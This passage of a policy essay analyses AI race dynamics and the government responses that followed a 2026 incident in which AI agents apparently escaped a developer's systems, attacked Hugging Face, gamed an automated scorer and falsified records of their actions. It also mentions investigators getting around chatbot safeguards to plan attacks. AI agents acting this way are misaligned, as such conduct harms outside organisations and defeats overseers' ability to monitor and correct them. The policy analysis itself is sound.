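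By a rough count in thezvi's article, the signatories make up about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's. The count uses LinkedIn's staff numbers, and people who didn't sign may have had many reasons, so it is weak evidence of what most employees think. The signatories' seniority is better evidence that leaders inside these companies see competition as a constraint. But The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the signatories disagree with each other. One OpenAI signatory wrote that companies must coordinate a slowdown for humanity to survive, and another opposed stopping.

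So many people signed the statement partly because it was vague. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that expects superintelligence to be catastrophic by default, thought it was much too soft. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, someone would close it at once, and nobody would begin a warning by praising the commute it might offer. Stronger wording would have been closer to what he believes, but fewer people would have signed.

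Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). When an open letter called for a six-month pause in 2023, he had thought a pause made little sense because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. Models then couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive people in any significant way. Studying alignment on them, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

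He gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The second is that the attack on Hugging Face persuaded him that a group of more capable agents with similar misalignment could do catastrophic damage. Researchers now have plenty to study in current models, and he thinks an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

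This argument about the value of waiting is stronger than it was in 2023, because researchers can now examine real transcripts of misbehaviour and test fixes on models that misbehave. Amodei's estimate of how much a year or two would help is still a judgement.

His plan has three steps:

- Each frontier company admits outside evaluators, the step that Anthropic promised to take on its own.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
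- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, above all China.

The evaluators come first because companies can't rely on an agreement that no one can check. In the race models' terms, evaluators could show that a rival was keeping its promises without revealing exactly how close it was to winning.

Other AI leaders replied quickly to Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown, but none of their replies committed a company to a slower pace. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*, quotes Sam Altman as saying that OpenAI had been discussing the need to pace the frontier for weeks. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that the direction was correct but the details needed work, according to The Indian Express. Musk later said that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new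 capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities from the public would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. Neither the US nor the Chinese government welcomed Amodei's plan.

Some critics accept that the race is dangerous but object to Amodei's role. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom but notes that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares. He doesn't want the industry to regulate itself. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that new rules would strangle small companies that can't afford to comply.

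The race model partly supports this complaint. In the model, having fewer teams usually reduces the danger, and Armstrong and colleagues even suggest encouraging groups to merge. A measure that makes AI development safer may therefore also protect the companies already ahead. That is a reason for someone other than those companies to write the rules, but it doesn't show that slowing down is unnecessary.

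### What companies could agree on

Antitrust law is an obstacle to the simplest agreement, a private deal between companies. It restricts deals between competitors because customers usually lose when rivals agree to hold back products. In June, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that it might prevent the coordinated pause that Anthropic had suggested. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination would be legally difficult, and he wants a waiver. This legal obstacle matters because the remedies for the unilateralist's curse require this kind of discussion and joint decision. A law that applied to every company would avoid the problem because the companies wouldn't need a private deal.

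Measurement is the other obstacle. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express compares Amodei's idea of a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement with arms control. Satellites could count missiles, but the 1963 test ban left out underground nuclear tests because other countries couldn't detect them from a distance. A data centre looks the same from outside whether its AI is training a successor or answering users' questions.

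On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made a more specific proposal. Companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would move each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate (*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, The Next Web, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure.

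Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each point in a passage, the model gives a probability to every word (or piece of a word) that might come next. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the words that did come next. If a model gave one word a probability of 1/2 and the next a probability of 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4, the same as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. A lower score is better, so a limit would set a score that models must not go below without approval.

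Perplexity is attractive as a limit because it is a single number that developers already know how to calculate. Barrett and Dannenberg's results suggest that a clear line could help companies cooperate, but companies could agree on a line without knowing where the danger begins. In the laboratory game, crossing the threshold caused the loss automatically. A company that went past an agreed perplexity limit might suffer no harm and gain an advantage, so somebody would have to detect and punish the breach.

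Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to work with other companies on measurement. But he objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that developers could easily manipulate it, and that a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

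The last objection is especially serious. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at completing tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a company could obey the limit and still build more capable agents. A limit on perplexity alone could therefore lead companies to put more effort into the kind of training that reinforced cheating before the attack on Hugging Face. Limits on several measures, including computing power and performance as an agent, would be harder to evade but also harder to negotiate.

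Kaplan and Pachocki both signed the July statement. Four months later, they still agreed that tools to pace frontier AI development were needed, but they disagreed about the first one proposed.

### "Others will build it anyway"

Companies often justify going ahead by saying that somebody else would build the same system. In his resignation post, quoted by Prothom Alo, Jacob Coxon described Anthropic's version as a belief that "no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". This justification is a prediction about what rivals would do if one company stopped. The existence of close rivals is evidence for that prediction, but doesn't show how they would react.

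Even if a company is right that a rival would be less careful, that may not justify building the system. Suppose a careful company would run a 5% risk of catastrophe and a careless one a 10% risk. If the careful company stops and its rival is certain to build the system instead, the risk doubles. If the rival has only a 40% chance of building it, stopping lowers the risk from 5% to 4%. The careful company should go ahead only if the rival's chance is above 50%.

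That calculation also assumes that the rival's system adds no danger if the careful company finishes first. If the rival builds its system anyway, with the same 10% risk, and the two risks are independent, the combined risk is 14.5%, compared with 10% if the careful company stays out. Taken literally, "others will build it anyway" is therefore an argument for staying out, unless the careful company's presence makes the others safer or prevents them from building.

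Amodei believes it does make them safer, and the spread of safety frameworks gives this view some support. But he admits that a company in the lead speeds up the whole field. Nobody has measured which effect is larger, and this is probably the most important factual question about Anthropic's strategy.

The prediction can also make itself true. The New Indian Express describes a two-player model, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, with four possible situations that depend on the players' interests. Both prefer to pause, both prefer to race, the leader is willing to pause but the one behind races to catch up, or both want to pause but each fears that the other won't. In the last case, that fear keeps the race going, and a reliable way to check whether the other has paused could end it, but better checking would change nothing if both prefer to race.

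Sincere people can wrongly predict what a rival will do. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible and at first decided to tell nobody. After war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he told colleagues. Bostrom and colleagues credit him with setting off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

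A company's behaviour can help outsiders tell a serious prediction about its rivals from an excuse. A company making a serious prediction would name the rival that could catch up, estimate how long that would take, and revise the prediction as evidence came in. Anthropic named no rival and gave no date when it explained why it dropped its pledge. Competition is also a poor reason to skip safeguards that a company can add without falling far behind, such as the monitoring OpenAI now applies to its agents during training.

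The clearest test is how a company responds to rules that would also bind its rivals. If competition is the only thing stopping it from being more careful, it should welcome such rules and help make them enforceable. Signing the July statement is weak evidence that a company would do so, because the signatories asked only for tools. Supporting a law that would delay its next model would be much stronger evidence. Amodei's November essay proposes legislation that includes limits on recursive self-improvement, but Anthropic's position will be easier to judge once there is a bill that would go against its commercial interests.

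Amodei writes in the same essay that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build the technology first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI couldn't be built safely. That promise is hard to reconcile with the reasoning in Anthropic's February policy. If less careful developers would continue, stopping would let them set the pace, no matter how dangerous the technology had turned out to be. Anthropic could make the promise easier to check by saying what evidence would persuade it to stop, and whether it would stop even if its rivals continued.

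## How governments have treated demonstrated and hypothetical risks

A government can set the same rules for every company in its territory, so a careful company doesn't have to fear losing to a careless local competitor. But legislators still have to decide how much evidence they need before they pass such rules. California's governor vetoed a strict AI safety bill in 2024, partly because he wanted regulation based on firmer evidence, and two years later he was asking for some of the same measures.

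### How much evidence a rule needs

In 2024 Rishi Bommasani, an AI researcher at Stanford University, and sixteen others called for AI policy based on science and evidence. They wrote that if policymakers pursued "highly committal policy", the risks should meet a high evidentiary standard. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that such demands can keep governments from acting and even from collecting the evidence they say they want.

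Casper and colleagues base part of their case on history. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". S. J. Green, who ran research at British American Tobacco and helped the company play down the danger of smoking, later wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". Casper and colleagues also point out that five of the seventeen people who wrote the 2024 article had ties to AI or technology companies that the article didn't disclose.

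These examples show that an industry can misuse a demand for proof, but not that the demand is always wrong. A conflict of interest is only a reason to check an argument more carefully. Casper and colleagues argue more persuasively that the existing evidence is lopsided because companies hold much of it and choose what to release. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, the company patched the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. A regulator who waits for better evidence may therefore depend on companies that would rather not supply it.

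Casper and colleagues suggest separating substantive rules, which limit what companies may do, from process rules, which govern how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet is a process rule. They accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules for AI, but they see it as a reason to pass process rules now, since those produce the missing evidence. They list fifteen process rules, such as registering frontier models with the government, having outsiders assess the risks, and reporting serious incidents.

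Bommasani and a larger group made similar proposals in 2025. They acknowledged that tobacco and fossil fuel companies had used scientific uncertainty to delay regulation. They wanted governments to encourage testing before release, make companies disclose their safety practices, monitor harm after release, and protect outside researchers from legal threats. The two groups therefore agree on most of what a government should do first, but they disagree about rules that restrict what companies can build or release. Bommasani's group wants strong evidence before a government passes such rules, while Casper and colleagues think a lack of evidence may not be decisive even for these.

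The larger group also suggested that governments agree in advance on which findings would trigger which rules, much as companies do in their safety frameworks. People who disagree about when the evidence will appear could then agree on how to respond to it.

This is a sensible way to handle most risks, but it works less well when the harm could come before the evidence. Process rules ease the evidence dilemma only if the reports arrive early enough to act on.

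### From a veto to a disclosure law

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047. According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), the bill would have required the largest AI developers to undergo outside safety audits, build a way to shut their models down, and accept clearer liability for harm. Several of the largest developers fiercely opposed it. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress also opposed it, writing to Governor Gavin Newsom that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties.

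Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He said the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science", a line that Casper and colleagues quote. But in the same message he agreed with the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, that California shouldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of how people used them.

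He then asked a group of experts to design something better. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, one of the group's three leaders, was a prominent opponent of SB 1047 and had signed the 2024 article on evidence-based policy. The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The report counted historical analysis, modelling and simulations as evidence, alongside empirical research. On that view, a state can prepare for a harm that nobody has yet observed if such evidence gives good reason to expect it.

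The experts applied this approach to loss of control. According to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*, they described new findings that models can lie strategically and exploit loopholes as "currently benign". They also considered the findings concrete evidence of behaviour that could make the risk of losing control harder to measure and might foreshadow later harm. This seems a fair description of laboratory evidence because it takes the experiments seriously, even though nobody was hurt, without treating them as a forecast.

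In July 2025, Wiener announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that he had expanded another bill, SB 53, around the experts' principle of "trust, but verify". Newsom signed it, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), the law covers companies that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and it requires the most of those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish a safety framework, and summarise a new model's capabilities and safety tests before they release it. About every three months, they must also send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million.

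Nearly all of these are process rules. A company has to explain how it manages catastrophic risk, but the state cannot reject the plan.

SB 53 requires companies to consider loss of control in their frameworks, because its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control and contributing to mass casualties or more than $1 billion of damage. But a company that actually loses control of a model has to report the loss of control only if it causes death or injury. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developer to get around safety controls.

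The attack on Hugging Face fits these categories badly. It injured nobody, and the known damage was far below $1 billion. Some agents falsified records of their actions, which might count as deceiving the developer, but the main target was an automated scorer. OpenAI may therefore have had no duty under the law to report the best-documented loss-of-control incident so far, although the law was meant to reveal such incidents.

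It is also hard to tell what SB 53 has produced. The frameworks and model reports are public, but the incident reports and the summaries about internal use go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the law exempts them from public-records requests. The office will start publishing anonymised summaries of incidents in 2027. The public learned about the July attack from Hugging Face and OpenAI.

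*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a long study from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace on how to implement SB 53, is more positive. It presents the law as a way out of the evidence dilemma, because companies must generate evidence that later laws can use. It notes that New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. It also argues that California needs better evaluators and fuller information about serious incidents, and that the state still has to respond to recursive self-improvement.

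Several people who worked on the study have since joined AI companies or the state government. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had co-led the 2025 expert group, joined Anthropic. One adviser went to OpenAI, and one writer went to the state office that receives the incident reports. Some of this movement is probably unavoidable, because few people understand frontier AI well enough to write rules for it. But the same small group now advises the state, works for it and works for the companies it regulates.

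### What California wants to add

In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wanted the law to require monitoring of models during training and testing, so that developers would notice attempts to break into other organisations' systems. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 two years earlier. Its support for the new rule is useful, but the rule would cost OpenAI little, because the company had already begun this monitoring and its rivals would have to pay for it too.

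Newsom went further on 18 September 2026 with the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26*. The order cites apparent attempts by individuals to make biological weapons with AI, and agents that hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months. It directs officials to study a "kill switch" for frontier models, auditors based inside the companies, independent checks of safety frameworks, and a wider definition of reportable incidents that would include loss of control. Newsom said the stakes were "too high to wait or delay action", as TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* reports.

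Two of those ideas, the kill switch and the outside auditors, were in the bill he had vetoed. CalMatters describes him as a likely presidential candidate in 2028, and public alarm about AI had grown, so politics may explain some of the change. But the change is also consistent with his request in 2024 for empirical evidence, since some emerged in the summer of 2026.

The officials' recommendations came out in November. Under them, the state would set safety standards instead of leaving them to the companies, and independent testers would check models throughout training and use (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Alondra Nelson, one of the four outside experts who advised on the recommendations, had signed the 2024 call for a high evidentiary standard. The incidents might have met that standard for her, although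 some of the proposals go well beyond what the incidents showed.

According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, companies would have 48 hours, instead of 15 days, to report a critical incident. The state would license auditors and might assign them to companies, so that auditors wouldn't depend on a company's favour. An employee of METR had told a state hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to keep good relationships with the companies they want to work with again.

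One of the two clearly substantive proposals would let officials order an AI model shut down immediately. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that they would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk that people will lose control. Officials could act before anyone was hurt, but they would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the danger, and the developer could then challenge the order in court. Because a shutdown is temporary and a judge can reverse it, this seems a reasonable standard for acting on uncertain evidence.

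The other proposal would let the state cap recursive self-improvement. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who supports the plan, explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that officials could limit how much computing power a company uses to have AI do AI research. There is less evidence for this proposal. The July attack showed that agents can get out of a company's systems, but it didn't show that automated research makes them uncontrollable, or how much automation would be too much.

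The officials also recommend making companies disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. California could start with this requirement and use the figures to decide where to set a cap. But Wiblin thinks full recursive self-improvement might begin as early as the summer of 2027. If he is right, the state would have only a few months to learn from the disclosures.

### Europe regulates before the harm

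The European Union started regulating loss of control independently of the incidents. Its AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models might cause harm on a very large scale. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of California's threshold. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice, written by independent experts, that companies can follow to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

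The code requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and doesn't require the loss to be permanent.

A company must do this assessment even though no model has yet caused a catastrophe. It has to work out how its model could contribute to a loss of control, test for the relevant abilities and tendencies, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. It must also decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, and go ahead only if the model's risk, plus a safety margin, stays within that level. It sends its reasoning to the Commission's AI Office. From August 2026, the Act lets the Commission fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever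 is higher. For a company with $20 billion in annual sales, the maximum fine would be $600 million.

| Measure | Status on 5 December 2026 | When loss of control creates a duty or a power |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | The developer of a very large model would have needed a way to shut it down |
| SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Large developers must plan for it, but must report it only after death or injury |
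| California's November recommendations | Not law | A serious risk of it would be enough for an emergency shutdown |
| EU code of practice | In use since 2025; signing is voluntary | Signatories must assess it for every model in the high-risk group |

The European rules are the strictest in force of the four, but under them each company estimates a probability that nobody can estimate reliably and sets its own limit on acceptable risk. As with a safety case, the main benefit is that officials can question the company's assumptions.

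The Act also applies mainly to models that companies put on the European market, so it may not apply to the internal research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. California's quarterly summaries do cover internal use, so the two systems partly fill each other's gaps.

### Washington's objections

The US federal government has instead emphasized growth over safety. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. He said that hand-wringing about safety wouldn't win the future and suggested that large companies that ask for safety rules may want protection from smaller competitors. He focused on growth and American leadership, and made little attempt to argue that the dangers weren't real.

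President Trump did make this argument in September 2026, after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown. But he mixed it with several others that need different answers.

Trump called the warnings a hoax and said that robots would not take over the world, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Nobody can prove him wrong about a takeover, but calling the warnings a hoax disputes the evidence behind them, which included attacks that Hugging Face, OpenAI and outside investigators had all documented.

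He also said that "whoever wins AI, wins". This is a claim about China, and someone could believe it while accepting that AI is very dangerous. More evidence of misalignment would weaken the claim only indirectly, by suggesting that the winner might not be able to control the result, which would make winning less valuable.

Trump's third argument was that the government already had "tremendous criminal and regulatory power" over AI companies, as he wrote in a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *'Traitors, Beware': Trump Blasts AI Critics, Dismisses Anthropic CEO's Call For Slowdown*. Prosecutors and regulators can punish a company after an attack, but that power helps less with human extinction, because nobody would be left to bring a case.

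His former AI adviser David Sacks instead questioned the companies' motives. Sacks thought they were trying to lock out newer rivals, and said that companies frightened of their own models could slow down without anyone's permission. The unilateralist's curse and the race models show why voluntary slowdowns might not be enough.

Economic interests don't fully explain these positions. California took in about 90% of all American venture capital in 2026, most of it for AI, and the money helped turn the state's deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). California has more to lose from a slowdown in AI than any other state, yet its government has proposed some of the strongest rules.

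Politicians in Washington were also divided. Vance said that Americans shouldn't fear AI but that its risks deserved attention. Trump conceded that "we can put guardrails", according to Mint's *Trump dismisses concerns over growing AI risks, rejects call to slow development*. The Republican senator Ted Cruz discussed legislation on catastrophic risks. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles*, House Speaker Mike Johnson feared that hasty rules would help China but wanted to agree on safeguards with the industry, while the Democrat Ro Khanna called for a full pause on self-improving AI.

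The administration settled for a voluntary agreement that no regulator can fine a company for breaking. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "statement of principles" that commits the companies to "robust internal controls" (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

Maggie Hassan, who will chair the Senate's homeland security committee when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, has promised early hearings and says that the threat from AI is "no longer theoretical". She was responding to tests by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that GAO staff got around the safeguards on Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT in less than 12 hours each, and used the answers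 to help plan a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid. The investigators judged the plans largely viable.

This is good evidence that people could misuse AI, although the office agreed that there were too few trials to compare the four systems. It provides almost no evidence on whether AI could escape control. If Congress legislates in response, it might write strong rules on what chatbots tell strangers but leave out the agents that companies run internally.

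Any bill would also need Trump's signature, or two-thirds of both houses to override a veto. Wiblin thinks the votes for an override aren't there yet. He thinks the new Congress is equally unlikely to block state laws. Trump signed an order against state AI laws in 2025, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, says he has opposed three federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). For now, state law remains the main source of binding American rules on frontier AI.

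### Beijing and London

China's response to the slowdown proposal was mostly about American intentions. Amodei had called for cooperation with China, but also for continued limits on the advanced chips it can buy. The Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesman who condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The state-run *Global Times* called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook".

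Neither needed to deny that AI is dangerous, and other Chinese officials say it is. The minister of state security had recently urged the country to speed up work on a system for preventing and managing AI security risks. According to a February 2025 count by Casper and colleagues, China had fully adopted three of their fifteen evidence-seeking measures: model registration, labels on AI-generated content and whistleblower protection. The United States had adopted one. But China's rules at the time dealt largely with online content, so they are weak evidence of how its government would treat loss of control.

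Lizzi Lee, an analyst at the Asia Society, asks what cooperation with China on AI safety would look like while the United States denies it the most powerful chips. Amodei's answer is that a secure lead would let American companies slow down without falling behind. Chinese officials have little reason to accept an agreement that keeps their country permanently in second place. This dispute would continue even if both governments agreed on exactly how dangerous AI was.

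Britain has started with the principle that humans must always keep control of AI. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister's Office published Andy Burnham's call for nations to agree to this principle (*We need to draw a line in the sand*). Burnham warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point and begin to improve itself without human direction. Britain will chair the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027, and he wants its members to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

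Burnham was asking governments to act on a danger that has not yet materialised. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, a December article in Business Quarter, reports that he wants international principles before a British AI bill, although a parliamentary committee had asked for a bill in September. In 2025, Casper and colleagues credited Britain with only one of their fifteen measures, the institute now called AISI. Britain has thus funded some of the best evidence about frontier models but has given itself little legal power to act on it.

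Almost any government could sign a promise to keep humans in control, which makes the idea attractive but also weak. The UN panel would say that OpenAI lost control in July, but people who use the stricter definition of losing control would disagree. Unless an agreement specifies which definition applies, each government would decide for itself whether the agreement had been broken.

### Whether the incidents changed the law

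The incidents certainly changed what people in power were willing to say. They have changed much less law.

In September Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which set standards for independent organisations that assess AI and create a public register of auditors. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* describes them as a way to stop companies from being the only judges of their own technology. The system isn't running yet, and Newsom's order gives officials until May 2027 just to publish the criteria for approving assessors. Illinois has also passed a law that requires outside safety auditors.

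In early September, the lawmakers behind the California, New York and Illinois laws asked AI companies to negotiate their own safety pact, with outside verification. They said AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

The quickest official action relied on existing law. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The Los Angeles Times reports that Bonta accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent business practices. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he says, OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

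A large advantage of this approach is that a court doesn't have to decide what the agents wanted, which people had argued about since July. One expert quoted in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* asked what more evidence of catastrophic risk anyone could need, short of a serious real-world incident. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected to words like "rogue" and blamed faulty reward functions for what the agents did. Bonta can win whichever of them is right. If a court agrees that the attack was foreseeable, companies will have a legal reason to guard against dangers that their own tests reveal, before anyone suffers serious harm.

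The lawsuit might also make companies more secretive. OpenAI published a detailed account of its failures, and a prosecutor could use such an account against the company. Casper and colleagues cite legal advice that warns companies against writing down the dangers of their products, since the documents may be used as evidence in court. They propose making the documentation compulsory so that candid companies are not at a disadvantage. California's SB 53 does this only in part, because it leaves out many incidents like the one in July.

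Legislators return to Sacramento on 7 December and can then introduce bills based on the November recommendations. CalMatters reports that the next governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law". Both measures would help, but only after somebody notices a problem. OpenAI disclosed its role in the July attack about two days after an alert led it to its agents, so a 48-hour deadline would have changed little. The long delays at OpenAI and Anthropic came before the companies realised what their agents had done. A duty to monitor models in training, which OpenAI proposed in August, would do more to shorten such delays than a faster reporting deadline or shutdown authority.
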